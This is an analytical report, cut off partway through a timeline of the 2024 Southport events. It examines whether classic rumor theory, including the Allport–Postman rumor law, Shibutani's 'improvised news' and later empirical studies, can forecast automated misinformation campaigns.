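# Can classic rumor theory forecast automated misinformation campaigns?

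## What does classic rumor theory say?

Rumor theory is a body of work in psychology and sociology about when unverified claims arise, why people repeat them, and how they change as they spread. Much of it goes back to the Second World War, when American officials and newspaper editors worried that rumors were damaging morale. The two main books are *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), by the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, and *Improvised News* (1966), by the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani. Together, they suggest that rumors grow when a matter is important to people, the evidence about it is unclear, and the institutions that ought to explain it say too little.

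Software can now write articles, clone voices and produce realistic video very cheaply, and some people use it to publish false content in bulk. If rumors grow under known conditions, someone who knew those conditions might be able to predict which topics and people such content will exploit. How much false content people produce, how far it spreads, how many people believe it and what harm follows are separate quantities, and a theory could forecast one of them well and the rest badly.

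### Rumor and its neighbors

Researchers use "rumor" for unverified statements, whether true or false, although in everyday speech the word usually means something false. DiFonzo and Bordia (2007), in *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, define rumors as unverified statements in circulation that people find useful, that arise where a situation is ambiguous or threatening, and that help people make sense of it or manage the risk. One of their examples comes from Hiroshima. In the week after the atomic bomb fell, some people there said that the Allies had used a fine gasoline mist, and others said that the bomb drew its energy from splitting small particles. The second explanation was right, but it was still a rumor because the people repeating it had no secure evidence for it.

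A rumor, here, is an unverified claim that people pass on because it matters to them, and it may prove true or false. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person sharing it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. The labels overlap because "rumor" concerns the evidence for a claim and the motive for passing it on, while the other two concern truth and intent. If an intelligence service invents and circulates a story about poisoned tap water, it is spreading disinformation. A worried parent who forwards the story is spreading both misinformation and a rumor. This mixture seems to be common. Donovan (2007) notes in *How Idle is Idle Talk?*, a history of the field, that some rumors begin as lies but that most of the people who pass them along are sincere.

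Gossip is evaluative talk about individuals, mostly about their private lives. It bonds people, shuts others out and teaches a group's norms, and it may rest on good evidence. Gossip and rumor can overlap. DiFonzo and Bordia give the example of President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky, which was gossip because it concerned private conduct and rumor because a sitting president's conduct had public consequences. An urban legend is a story with a plot and a moral, such as the one about the girl in a stalled car who hears knocking and learns that it is her boyfriend's corpse, hanging from a branch above. Legends move from town to town and decade to decade with the details changed, whereas a rumor concerns a particular place and time, such as a claim that a local dam will burst tonight. This makes rumor more promising to forecast.

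### Pearl Harbor and the rumor law

Allport and Postman set out their theory in "The Basic Psychology of Rumor" (1945), which Schramm reprinted in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1954). The paper begins with the weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The attack affected every American, and mobilization was about to change most people's lives. The government had introduced censorship, which was fairly mild but unfamiliar, and nobody seemed sure how bad the damage was. Rumors spread that the fleet was "wiped out", that the Japanese held Hawaii, and that Washington did not dare to admit the losses. On February 20, 1942, Allport and Postman asked about 200 college students whether the losses were greater than the official report had stated. Sixty-eight percent said yes. Three days later, President Roosevelt devoted an entire broadcast to denying the rumors.

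Allport and Postman drew two conditions for rumor from cases like this. Importance is how much the subject matters to the people who hear the claim. Ambiguity is how unsettled the available evidence leaves the facts, and it can arise in several ways. Authentic news may not reach people, as often happened to isolated troops. People may receive conflicting reports, none more credible than another. Or they may distrust a clear official account, as happened after Pearl Harbor. Ambiguity therefore depends on the audience as well as the facts, so it can remain high even after a government publishes an accurate account. Wartime rumor fighters had a similar view. Hall (2021), in *New Collection Online*, reproduces a chart from the Library of Congress's rumor collection that marks in red the places where rumor "breeds quickly", including "unauthorized news" and "conflicting opinion".

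The 1945 paper stated only that rumors circulate in proportion to the importance and the ambiguity of their subject, which leaves open how the two combine. The 1947 book settled on multiplication. The rumor law, as people now call it, is

R ~ i × a

where R is the amount of rumor in circulation, i is importance, a is ambiguity, and the sign between them means "varies with". (The two men adapted it from earlier work on how people make predictions, without fitting it to any count of rumors, and the psychologist Ralph Rosnow later revised it to bring in anxiety.)

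The multiplication is the interesting part. Put importance and ambiguity on a scale from 0 to 1 and compare the product with a plain sum:

| Importance | Ambiguity | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.8 |

The top row might be an election whose result everyone knows and accepts. It matters enormously but leaves nothing to speculate about, so the product gives no rumor, while the sum gives 0.9. The row below it might be a boundary dispute between two villages on another continent, which is very unclear but interests no one in the group. Either factor alone can eliminate rumor under a product, but not under a sum.

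Because the theory multiplies importance by ambiguity, reducing ambiguity also lowers predicted rumor most on the topics people care about most. Halving ambiguity from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers predicted rumor from 0.72 to 0.36 when importance is 0.9, but only from 0.16 to 0.08 when importance is 0.2. If the theory added the two instead, the same change would lower predicted rumor by 0.4 in both cases.

Multiplying importance by ambiguity requires a scale with a real zero, which questionnaires seldom have. On a scale from 1 to 7, a topic rated 7 for importance and 1 for ambiguity has a product of 7, while a topic rated 3 and 2 has a product of 6. Relabeling the same answers from 0 to 6 changes the products to 0 and 2, which reverses the order. Anyone forecasting with the law therefore has to decide what counts as no importance and no ambiguity before looking at the results.

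The law covers only one of the four outcomes, spread, because R is rumor in circulation. Allport and Postman wrote in a footnote to the 1945 paper that they could not go into why people believe some rumors and not others, and the formula has no term for harm.

### How a story changes in the retelling

Allport and Postman studied the content of rumors in the laboratory, using something close to the children's game of telephone. They projected a detailed picture, such as a battle scene or the inside of a subway car. Someone described it, with about twenty details, to a volunteer who could not see the screen. That volunteer told the next one, and so on through six or seven people, while an audience compared each version with the picture. More than forty groups took part, including students, army trainees, hospital patients, police officials and schoolchildren.

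The stories changed in much the same way each time. Allport and Postman called the loss of detail *leveling*. About 70 percent of the details disappeared within five or six retellings, most of them early on, and what remained was short enough for people to repeat almost by rote. In *sharpening*, the few surviving details come to dominate. In one chain every speaker kept the phrase about a man "remonstrating" with a boy, apparently because the word was odd. In *assimilation*, tellers bend the story toward what they already expect or care about. A drugstore in the middle of a block moved to the corner, where drugstores usually stood, kilometers became miles, and a Red Cross truck full of explosives became a truck full of medical supplies. One picture showed a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man, and in more than half of the experiments that used it, the Black man held the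 razor by the end. Allport and Postman thought that a familiar stereotype could produce this change even among tellers who felt no hostility.

Allport and Postman also acknowledged that their experiments were artificial. Their volunteers were trying to be accurate, had no stake in the story and could not question the person who told it to them. The researchers expected these conditions, except the ban on questions, to make the laboratory stories more accurate than real rumors. They concluded that a rumor is never a valid guide to belief or conduct, which is a broad claim to base on experiments in which people described slides to each other.

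It is also unclear how much of this applies to sharing on a phone. Someone who reposts a video passes it on whole, so there is little room for leveling. Assimilation presumably still occurs, but in which videos people choose to repost and what captions they add.

### Wish, fear and wedge-driving

Robert Knapp, a teaching fellow in psychology at Harvard, helped edit a Boston newspaper column that collected and debunked rumors. In *A Psychology of Rumor*, Knapp (1944) tried to organize the whole subject. The part that lasted is his division of rumors by the feeling they express. Wish rumors, or "pipe dreams", describe what people hope for, such as Hitler's death within the year. Fear rumors, or "bogies", describe what they dread. After a coal ship sank by accident near the Cape Cod Canal, a rumor spread in New England that it had been torpedoed with thousands of nurses aboard. Wedge-driving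 rumors attack some group on the teller's own side, such as claims that the Army was throwing away whole sides of beef, that the Russians were greasing their guns with American butter, or that Jews were dodging the draft.

Hostile, or wedge-driving, rumors outnumbered hopeful ones by about 33 to 1 among 1,000 rumors from 1942. According to Smithsonian magazine's *World War II Rumor Clinics Helped America Battle Wild Gossip*, 65.9 percent were wedge-driving, 25.4 percent expressed fear, 2 percent expressed wishes and 6.7 percent fitted none of these types. Allport and Postman gave the same figures in round numbers and cited Knapp's article for them.

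The exact percentages may be skewed, because newspapers asked the public to send in rumors, and people were probably more likely to report a slander against their neighbors than a cheerful story about peace by Christmas. The ranking seems more reliable. The Office of War Information, the US government's propaganda and information agency, went through 4,500 rumors from an eleven-month period, and its *Rumours in Wartime* (1943) ranks hate rumors first, anxiety rumors second and "escape" rumors third. But the mix changed with events. Knapp told The Harvard Crimson in 1942 (*Faculty Members Edit Rumor Clinic*) that wishful rumors had been common at the beginning of the war and that wedge-driving rumors took over once America was in it and losing battles. By the eve of victory, nearly all the rumors were about the war ending.

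Allport and Postman explained the hostility by arguing that rumors both explain and relieve emotional strain. A family that misses its son or cannot buy meat wants a reason, and blaming someone gives them one. When people can't get at the real cause, they take their anger out on a group they already dislike. Existing hostility therefore indicates whom a rumor will blame, which the formula leaves out because importance and ambiguity indicate only its subject and timing.

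The Office of War Information found that factual denials did little against hate rumors, because when one was exposed, another expressing the same hatred replaced it. If so, ambiguity mattered least in the largest class of wartime rumors, which is a difficulty for the theory. Allport and Postman could fairly reply that people who refuse to believe a denial are, by their definition, still in an ambiguous situation. But that reply makes it hard to say in advance what would count as low ambiguity.

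### Rumor as improvised news

Shibutani took a kinder view of the people who spread rumors. In *Improvised News* (1966), he described what people in a crisis do when formal news channels fail. His main case was the Japanese Americans whom the US government interned during World War II. His encyclopedia article *Rumor*, written while the book was still a manuscript, summarizes the argument. People who face a decision want news, which the press or some authority normally provides. When demand exceeds supply, they pool what they know, throw out what does not fit and settle on the most plausible account. This is why censorship leads to rumors, as does a disaster that cuts communications. Once the decision is past, demand drops and the rumors lose their urgency.

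The idea of official silence comes from classic rumor theory. It means a period in which the institution that people expect to inform them says nothing or too little. The result is an information gap, a public demand for news that trusted sources are not yet meeting. Allport and Postman's formula has no separate term for silence, but silence can raise ambiguity, which is one of its terms. In Shibutani's account, silence reduces the supply of news and, once people notice the censorship, also increases their demand for unofficial news.

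The *Queen Mary*, an ocean liner turned troop carrier, is a good example. In early 1942 it made an unexpected visit to Boston Harbor, which officials would not explain even though anyone near the water could see the ship. According to Smithsonian magazine, the rumors in Boston included claims that the Army was sending Black soldiers to Europe on a suicide mission, that the troops had mutinied, that no Jewish soldiers were aboard, and that the ship had sunk with great loss of life. Knapp received scores of rumors about the ship for his column but did not address them because troop movements were secret. The Office of War Information recognized the problem in general terms and called it unavoidable.

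The two theories are more compatible than their authors' tone suggests. If D is the demand for news and S is the supply that people trust, importance can be treated as D and ambiguity as the share of demand that goes unmet, (D − S)/D. Their product is D − S, which is Shibutani's gap. For example, if people want ten pieces of information and get four they trust, importance is 10, ambiguity is 0.6 and the product is 6, or ten minus four. Neither book contains this derivation, but it shows why later researchers can use both theories together. *Rumors Have Rules*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, for example, takes uncertainty and significance from Allport and Postman, and lack of trust in official information from Shibutani.

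Classic rumor theorists disagreed mainly about accuracy. Allport and Postman thought retelling makes a story less accurate, while Shibutani thought its accuracy depends on how excited people are. When excitement is mild, people pass reports along familiar networks and check them, and the version they settle on is reasonably accurate. In a catastrophe or a mob, they become less critical and pass reports to strangers, and the content reflects the mood. Shibutani also described bored people who pass rumors on for amusement without believing them. In that case, a rumor's spread is very weak evidence that people believe it.

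### Where automated campaigns come in

In this report, an automated campaign is an organized effort that uses AI to produce or post misleading content in large quantities, for political ends or for money. Synthetic media means images, video, audio or text that AI has generated or substantially altered. Miscaptioned media is genuine footage presented with a false date, place or story, and it can serve the same purpose without AI.

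Shibutani was mostly skeptical that deliberate rumor campaigns could succeed. *Rumor* records that publicists made extravagant claims for their planted stories, and that outsiders could seldom check them. Planting is hard because the story changes into whatever the target group finds plausible. Two methods seemed to work better: exploiting rumors that people were already telling, and staging events that made a rumor credible. A fake photograph of an explosion is a way to stage an event with little effort. An operator who can post thousands of versions of a story doesn't need to guess which one people will find plausible, because the audience will pick it out.

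The same operator may be able to increase ambiguity as well as exploit it. Donovan argues that people who discuss rumors often create the ambiguity themselves, so a forecaster cannot judge how ambiguous a situation is from the official evidence alone.

Classic rumor theory has more difficulty forecasting production than spread. In the theory, people pass on rumors that matter to them. An operator who runs a network of automated accounts may not care about the subject, and the i in the formula measures its importance to the audience. If operators seek attention for advertising money or reach, they should produce more on topics where importance and ambiguity are both high, and the law could forecast production as well as spread. If they work through a list of targets from a government or a paying client, the law gives no reason to expect that pattern, and at best it can forecast which of their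 efforts people pick up.

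## Has the rumor law survived testing?

Allport and Postman adapted their law from a 1938 study of prediction by the psychologist Douglas McGregor, who had argued that people's own attitudes color their predictions most when the evidence is ambiguous and the issue matters to them. Applying this to rumor is plausible, since people who repeat a rumor are often guessing too. But a rumor needs a chain of people willing to talk, not just one person's judgment. Reviewing the field in the 1960s, Shibutani wrote in *Rumor* that the law includes the important variables but that nobody had demonstrated the exact relationship between them.

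The law makes several claims that could fail separately. It predicts that rumor rises with importance and with ambiguity, that these two factors multiply, and that little else matters. Researchers have tested the first claim most thoroughly.

### Importance

Some early evidence came from American housing projects. In 1948 the psychologist Leon Festinger and his colleagues studied a rumor that a community worker who was trying to set up a nursery school was a communist. As Shibutani recounts, 62 percent of residents with children aged one to five had heard it, compared with 28 percent of the others. In a second project, Festinger, Stanley Schachter and Kurt Back planted a rumor that one of the residents' activities would get national publicity, and it mostly reached people who had taken a prominent part in that activity. Both results fit the law, although parents of small children also tend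 to know each other, which may explain some of the gap in the first project.

Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, ran a stronger test in a girls' school. The principal abruptly took four students out of their classroom, and the researchers planted a rumor that linked them to some missing examinations. Where most people were unsure what was going on, they passed on the planted rumor far more, and made up far more new rumors, when the issue was important to them. Because the experimenters staged the puzzling event, the rumors cannot have caused the confusion, a possibility that most studies of rumor outside the laboratory can't rule out.

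The same experiment did not support Allport and Postman's other main idea, that stories become distorted in retelling, because Schachter and Burdick found no distortion of the planted rumor. Theodore Caplow, who studied American soldiers in the South Pacific during the war, found that many reports became more accurate as they spread. Shibutani's explanation is that people don't easily forget details that affect them personally. The law seems to have held up better outside the laboratory than the experiments Allport and Postman published with it.

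Importance doesn't explain every rumor, though, because people also pass on stories that affect nobody they know. In *Utilitarian and Hedonic Motives of Rumor Transmission*, Lee (2014) cites a story about a "zombie" who attacked the drive-through window of a McDonald's in Toledo, Ohio, because she wanted Chicken McNuggets at 6:30 in the morning. Readers don't need this story to make any decision. Lee argued that rumor research had concentrated on people's need for information and neglected entertainment.

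Lee showed college students tweets containing rumors about contaminated products, varying how informative and sensational the rumors were. Students found the informative rumors more believable, which strengthened their wish to check the facts and to inform others, but only the wish to check the facts was associated with a greater likelihood of sharing. Sensational rumors aroused more emotion, which directly raised the likelihood of sharing. Lee had expected emotion to work by making the rumors fun to share, but the data did not support this. The students reported how likely they were to share a rumor, which is weaker evidence than counting what they shared.

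The law could still hold if "importance" included anything that excites people. But a forecaster would then have to rate each story's emotional pull as well as the stakes of its subject, and the story may not exist yet when the forecast is due. If importance means only stakes, the law will fail to predict much of what people share for other reasons.

### Anxiety and belief

The law also leaves out emotion, which Rosnow considered a fault. In work published from 1980 onward, he rebuilt the theory around four conditions: personal anxiety (how apprehensive someone feels), general uncertainty (widely shared doubt about what is happening), credulity (readiness to believe the rumor), and outcome-relevant involvement (how much the result will affect the person). The last replaced importance, which researchers had found hard to measure. He thought people pass on rumors to cope with anxiety and uncertainty,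 because a rumor can explain events and give them a reason for what they do. They mostly repeat what they find credible, but when they are very anxious they pay less attention to whether a story makes sense.

Anthony (1973), in *Anxiety and Rumor*, had already found some support for the role of anxiety. She classed four groups of eight people as high or low in anxiety, using a questionnaire about how anxious the members generally were. She then gave each group a rumor on a subject that concerned it, through one member chosen on the basis of relationships within the group. The high-anxiety groups spread the rumor more. Members' ratings of the subject's importance did not differ significantly between the groups, so Anthony concluded that importance could not explain the difference in spread.

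The study was very small. Members of a group hear rumors from each other, so the comparison has closer to four independent observations than 32. With so few people, finding no difference in importance is also weak evidence that none existed.

Anxious people may differ from calm people in other ways, such as how much they talk, so Walker and Beckerle (1987), in *The effect of state anxiety on rumor transmission*, made some people anxious. They asked 24 college students to retake an examination orally. While waiting, half watched a classmate fail the oral test and half went over easy sample questions. The students who had seen the failure repeated rumors more eagerly. They also seemed to repeat them less accurately, but that difference was not statistically significant.

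Students repeated rumors that raised anxiety just as often as rumors that lowered it, so relief can't be their only motive. But besides causing anxiety, watching a classmate fail gives students news about the test and something to talk about. Donovan also cites a 1980 study by Jaeger, Anthony and Rosnow and Rosnow's 1991 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) as evidence that anxiety affects how readily people pass on rumors.

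If anxiety drives rumor, one might expect frightening rumors to spread better than hopeful ones. Walker and Blaine (1991), in *The virulence of dread rumors*, studied frightening rumors in a field experiment, and Knapp's wartime collection contained far more fear than hope. But Donovan notes that Nkpa, in a 1975 study of the Nigerian civil war, found that "pipe dreams" predominated and that wedge-driving rumors were fairly rare.

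Pezzo and Beckstead (2006) posed the most serious challenge to the anxiety account in *A Multilevel Analysis of Rumor Transmission*. They studied rumors after a college student died suddenly of meningitis, and rumors during the sniper shootings around Washington, DC. Earlier researchers had mostly compared different people, often in situations that caused only moderate anxiety, but they focused on differences between rumors the same person had heard. In both cases, people were much more likely to pass on rumors they believed, while how anxious a rumor made them usually had no overall effect.

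Anxiety did matter in combination with belief, which had its strongest effect on the rumors that caused the most anxiety. Rosnow expected roughly the reverse, that very anxious people stop caring whether a rumor is plausible. Anxiety about the situation in general, rather than about a given rumor, had its own effect in the sniper study.

Comparing anxious people with calm people can suggest which audiences will pass on rumors, but forecasting which topics will attract rumors requires comparing topics, and most of the anxiety experiments did not do that. Pezzo and Beckstead's comparison comes closer, and in it belief mattered more than anxiety. If people mainly repeat what they believe, a theory of how rumors spread has to account for belief, which Allport and Postman set aside, even though some people will still share things they don't believe.

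Rosnow's revision may also be more compatible with the law than it looks. People seldom worry about an outcome that doesn't affect them, and they usually worry more when they don't know what will happen. Anxiety may therefore result partly from importance and ambiguity, in which case experiments on anxiety test the law indirectly.

### Critical ability

In 1953 Chorus proposed adding the critical ability of the people who hear a rumor. The usual way of writing the revised law is

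R ~ i × a × (1/c)

where c is critical ability. Doubling c halves the predicted amount of rumor, and so does halving ambiguity. Someone who sees only that rumor has fallen cannot tell whether the audience became more careful or the evidence became clearer, so the extra term is useful only if a researcher measures it separately.

If an audience is equally critical about every subject, c also has no effect on which subject ranks highest. It would help a forecaster compare audiences, but it would help compare subjects only where people are more critical about some than others, as they may well be about politics.

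According to Donovan, Chorus thought that a rumor may become more accurate as it passes through critical people, who do not necessarily stop it. Caplow's soldiers, for example, tried to check what they heard, dropped details that officials denied, and cut unreliable people out of the networks through which they got their news. R misses these changes in content because it measures only how much rumor there was.

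### Doubt on Twitter

Social media let researchers follow a rumor minute by minute. Onook Oh, Manish Agrawal and Raghav Rao (2013) used rumor theory to analyze how anxiety and the certainty of information interact in tweets from several crises. In *Could This Be True?* (2016), Starbird, Spiro and colleagues studied how often people express doubt when they post about a rumor. They collected about 10.6 million tweets from the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 and 5.4 million from the hostage siege at a Sydney café in December 2014, and picked out six rumors from these tweets. Three people labeled every distinct tweet about each rumor by whether it affirmed or denied the claim and whether it expressed uncertainty.

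| Rumor | True? | Tweets | Expressing uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man had planned to propose to a woman who was a victim of the Boston bombs | No | 3,146 | 2% |
| US government agents carried out the Boston bombing | No | 3,568 | 43% |
| A missing student was a Boston suspect | No | 27,934 | 12% |
| A Sydney radio host had spoken to a hostage | Yes | 2,679 | 23% |
| Police were raiding homes in Lakemba, a mainly Muslim suburb of Sydney | No | 1,338 | 11% |
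| The Sydney gunman was wearing an explosive device | No | 2,583 | 23% |

The figures show no obvious relationship between doubt and volume. The first two rumors attracted similar numbers of tweets, although people expressed doubt roughly twenty times as often in the second. But six rumors are too few to test the law. The researchers also chose the rumors themselves, and nobody measured how important each one was to the people posting.

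The rumor about the missing student is more informative because Starbird and colleagues could track it over time. After the FBI released photographs of the suspects, people on Reddit and Twitter suggested that one of them looked like a student who had disappeared a month earlier. For several hours the rumor drew fewer than ten tweets a minute, and 72 percent of these expressed uncertainty. At 2:50 a.m. on April 19, someone incorrectly tweeted that Boston police had named the student over the scanner. Twelve minutes later the rumor was drawing 653 tweets a minute. From the scanner tweet onward, only 13 percent expressed uncertainty.

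This appears to contradict the law, since the rumor surged just as doubt collapsed. Allport and Postman's defenders could answer that the evidence was still ambiguous because the police had not named the student. But in the theory, ambiguity also depends on the audience, and many of the people posting seemed to consider the matter settled. I think Pezzo and Beckstead's results suggest a more natural explanation, that ambiguity and a strong wish to identify the bombers started the rumor, and a confident, specific claim then made it believable enough to spread widely.

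Two of the other rumors also moved from speculation to flat assertion. Lee describes an experiment by Dubois, Rucker and Tormala (2011) that may help explain the change. A claim about a brand began with a qualifier such as "I have some doubt", and the qualifier had disappeared by the time the fourth person heard it. So a rumor can come to sound more certain as people retell it, even if no one finds new evidence.

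Expressed uncertainty is also an imperfect sign of real uncertainty. In each of the six rumors, more than half of the uncertain tweets contained what Starbird and colleagues call shields, such as "apparently" or "could be", which protect the writer if the claim proves false. About a third of all uncertain tweets asked leading questions, which make clear what the writer wants readers to think. Someone who asks why Navy SEALs were at the marathon, for example, may already be sure of the answer.

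The best evidence in these data for the role of ambiguity comes from Lakemba. Twenty police officers happened to be visiting the local mosque for training during the siege, and rumors of raids began to circulate. At 12:50 p.m. the Australian Federal Police tweeted that the reports were incorrect. People retweeted this 475 times, and afterward only 39 more tweets affirmed the rumor. Starbird and colleagues conclude that the denial effectively ended the rumor, but the main burst of affirming tweets had finished about 45 minutes before the denial, so part of the decline may have happened anyway.

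### Measuring "spread power" from text

Jahanbakhsh-Nagadeh, Feizi-Derakhshi and colleagues tried to turn the law into software in *A Model to Measure the Spread Power of Rumors* (2020). Their program calculates 42 features of the wording of a Persian-language post. Twenty-eight are meant to capture importance, and they include words that express fear, superlatives, repeated letters, and the names of people and places. The other 14 are meant to capture ambiguity, and they include question marks, pronouns, exclamation marks and words such as "if". The program weights the features, combines them into an importance score and an ambiguity score, and multiplies the two scores to get the post's "spread power".

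The researchers compared the scores of false and true posts, using 783 of each from Twitter and 882 of each from Telegram, a messaging service. Despite the score's name, they did not compare it with how far any post spread. They also chose the weights that best separated false posts from true ones, so a difference in the final score is partly a result of how they built it. On Telegram, they drew on the channels of Iranian news agencies for posts that were not rumors, so that comparison is at least partly between rumors and professional news writing.

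The paper is also inconsistent about its main result. According to the abstract, false rumors rarely have more spread power than true ones, but according to the body, they have more on average in both datasets. The table below shows the averages, and its last column is average importance multiplied by average ambiguity, as a rough check.

| Posts | Importance | Ambiguity | Reported spread power | Importance × ambiguity |
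|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, false | 0.217 | 0.137 | 0.135 | 0.030 |
| Twitter, true | 0.274 | 0.114 | 0.103 | 0.031 |
| Telegram, false | 0.326 | 0.274 | 0.242 | 0.089 |
| Telegram, true | 0.361 | 0.269 | 0.218 | 0.097 |

The reported spread power is about two to five times the product of the averages. The average of the products can exceed the product of the averages if the same posts score high on both factors, but that tendency would have to be extremely strong to explain a gap this big. It seems more likely that the researchers rescaled some of the scores. The product of the averages, which is only a rough check, is slightly higher for true posts in both datasets.

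False posts scored lower on importance in both datasets, presumably because news reports contain more names, numbers and dates. This suggests that the features measure style. Importance depends on the audience and ambiguity on the evidence, and a post's punctuation is a poor guide to either. The model may still be useful for detecting false posts. On Telegram, adding the spread-power score to the other features raised a classifier's F-measure, which combines how many false posts it catches and how often it is right, from 0.762 to 0.828. But the researchers assumed that importance and ambiguity multiply and never measured spread, so their results provide no evidence for the law.

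### Do talkers make the ambiguity?

DiFonzo and Bordia treat ambiguity as a feature of the situation. In one of their examples, General Motors announced the closure of a plant in Ypsilanti, Michigan, but left basic questions unanswered, and rumors followed. An outsider could have listed those questions before hearing any rumors. Donovan's objection that talkers often create the ambiguity themselves applies to other kinds of rumors.

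Donovan's own evidence comes from internet newsgroups where people argued about stories of attempted kidnappings in shopping malls and theme parks. Believers usually passed a story on without explaining why no newspaper had reported the crime. When skeptics asked, believers supplied an explanation, such as that Disney had paid everyone to keep quiet. Others insisted that nobody could know how many children had disappeared this way, which Donovan calls protective uncertainty. The question could have been investigated, but they preferred to leave it unsettled because that preserved the warning.

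The rumor that Paul McCartney had died in 1966 and been replaced by a lookalike is a more extreme case. McCartney was alive and denied it, but believers treated the denials as part of the cover-up. Shibutani's theory would predict that people pool what they know, whereas the sociologist Barbara Suczek found that believers and skeptics settled into fixed camps. The sociologist Terry Ann Knopf, who studied rumors during the American race riots of 1967 to 1969, argued that much of the ambiguity came from the underlying conflict, so the same incident would be far less ambiguous to people who were not already hostile to each other.

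If talk creates ambiguity, finding the two together does not show that ambiguity causes rumor. A simple model illustrates the problem. Suppose that the facts alone produce ambiguity b, and that each unit of rumor adds k units more. Then a = b + kR, and substituting this into R = i × a gives

R = (i × b) / (1 − i × k)

as long as i × k is less than 1. With importance at 0.9 and b at only 0.1, the ordinary law gives 0.09. If k is 0.5, rumor rises to about 0.16, and if k is 1 it rises to 0.9. None of the theorists proposed this equation, but it captures Donovan's objection fairly well. On a subject that people care about intensely, a tiny gap in the evidence could support a great deal of rumor, and someone who judged ambiguity from the official record would badly underestimate it.

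The objection does not refute the law in every setting. Donovan's main cases are urban legends, which survive for decades and have time to adapt to skeptics. In Schachter and Burdick's school, the experimenters created confusion and rumors followed. Breaking news seems closer to the school than to the newsgroups, at least in its first few hours. Donovan's account probably fits long-running disputes better, such as those over vaccines or contested elections. To forecast rumors in those disputes, a forecaster would need to measure how uncertain each audience is.

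### The untested multiplication

Rumor seems to increase with importance when a situation is unclear, and Schachter and Burdick's experiment is good evidence for this. The evidence that ambiguity encourages rumor is less direct, consisting mostly of cases and the many rumors researchers find in confused situations. The claim that little else matters looks wrong, because belief and emotion also affect what people pass on.

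Showing that importance and ambiguity each matter does not establish that they multiply. When ambiguity is high, greater importance raises both the sum and the product of the two factors, so an experiment under that condition alone cannot distinguish the two rules. When ambiguity is 0.1, raising importance from 0.2 to 0.9 raises the product by only 0.07 but the sum by 0.7. A test therefore has to vary both factors and check whether importance matters less when the evidence is clear. Pezzo and Beckstead found a similar interaction between belief and anxiety, so the method is feasible in the field. None of the studies above applies it to importance and ambiguity, and Shibutani's judgment from the 1960s still appears to hold.

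A more precise test would estimate the strength of each factor from data. In the equation R = k × i^α × a^β, where k is a constant, the law sets α and β both to 1. Suppose researchers counted rumors on many subjects and found that α was 0.3. Doubling importance would then raise rumor by about 23 percent instead of doubling it. The law would still rank subjects in a sensible order, but its predictions of how much rumor each one produces would be far off.

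Current researchers mostly don't use the equation. The framework from Issues in Science and Technology lists the law's two terms, importance and ambiguity, alongside novelty, emotion, repetition and a person's position in a social network. It is still reasonable to expect rumors about subjects that are both important and unclear. But nobody has established how much rumor to expect about a subject that is very important and almost settled, such as an election a week after the count.

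## Does official silence produce rumors?

Official silence is the easiest part of rumor theory to observe. Measuring importance or ambiguity takes a survey, but anyone can note when a police force spoke and what it left out. If silence produces rumors, a forecaster could watch for silences as they happen.

But finding silence and rumor together is weak evidence that silence causes rumor. Officials tend to say least about confusing, serious or legally delicate events, which are the same events people want to talk about. The troops aboard the *Queen Mary* would have interested people in Boston even if the Army had explained the ship's visit. A clean test would compare similar events that differed only in what officials said, and the existing research mostly falls short of that.

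### A campus lockdown

In 2017 the psychologist Nickolas Jones and three colleagues published a study in PNAS about an American university that locked down after a shooting. They examined Twitter posts from the local community and surveyed 3,890 students. They argued that rumors arise when official updates are missing or irregular. Students who came across more conflicting information during the lockdown reported more distress.

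That finding concerns harm more than spread, and the direction of causation is uncertain. Conflicting reports may frighten people, but frightened people also check their phones more and see more conflicting reports, and both could happen at once. Since the anxious students in Walker and Beckerle's experiment repeated rumors more eagerly, a long gap between updates might start a cycle in which rumors cause distress and distressed people pass on more rumors. To isolate the effect of silence, researchers would have to vary the timing of official messages, which no university could ethically do during a real shooting.

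### When demand for news outruns supply

Shibutani described rumor as a response to unmet demand for news, and researchers can now measure both the demand and the supply. Pietro Gravino and colleagues did so for Italy during COVID-19, using online searches for a word such as "coronavirus" to measure demand and the volume of news about it to measure supply. Nature Human Behaviour published their article in 2022, and an earlier version, *Assessing disinformation through the dynamics of supply and demand* (2021), gives the main results.

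Searches, which reflect demand, helped predict later news more often than news helped predict later searches. A simple linear model, in which each day's figures depend on those of the days before, worked for almost every keyword. Figures from more than two to four days earlier made little difference.

Disinformation followed people's searches more quickly and precisely than news in general did. Gravino and colleagues suggest that ordinary news organizations also try to cover every subject, while producers of fake news can simply pursue attention. At least some people who make false content therefore seem to choose subjects based on what the public wants to know.

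The study's relevance to official silence is less clear, because the Italian government published a great deal during the pandemic. *News ecosystem dynamics* (2024), a later study of Italian news, tracked search terms that included the Italian words for "bulletin", "decree", "data" and "map", so part of the demand seems to have been for official information. Demand can exceed supply because officials say too little, or because an alarmed public wants answers that nobody has.

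The size of the gap is also hard to measure, because searches and articles come in different units. Suppose an index of searches rises from 20 to 100 while the number of articles rises from 200 to 600. Demand has grown fivefold and supply threefold, so supply has fallen behind, but subtracting one number from the other doesn't show how many articles are missing. A forecast that uses Shibutani's gap needs a baseline, such as the usual ratio of articles to searches.

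Daily totals also hide gaps that last only hours. During the Sydney siege, the false rumor of police raids in Lakemba had mostly stopped spreading before police denied it that afternoon. Two recent British cases developed nearly as fast, and public records show much of what police said and when.

### Southport, July 2024

On July 29, 2024, a 17-year-old stabbed three girls to death in Southport, a seaside town near Liverpool. Riots followed there and in many other English towns. Most of the timeline below comes from the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), in which Serena Kennedy, the chief constable of Merseyside Police, described her force's decisions.

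| When | What police said in public | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 29 | They have arrested a 17-year-old "originally from Cardiff". Some hours later, they say he was "born in Cardiff". | Claims spread that he is an asylum seeker, along with a false name. |
| July 30, 7:40 p.m. | | About 70 people leave the area of a vigil and head for the mosque. Violence starts within seven minutes of their arrival. |
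| July 31, 4:43 p.m. | | Police email prosecutors to suggest a joint press conference. |
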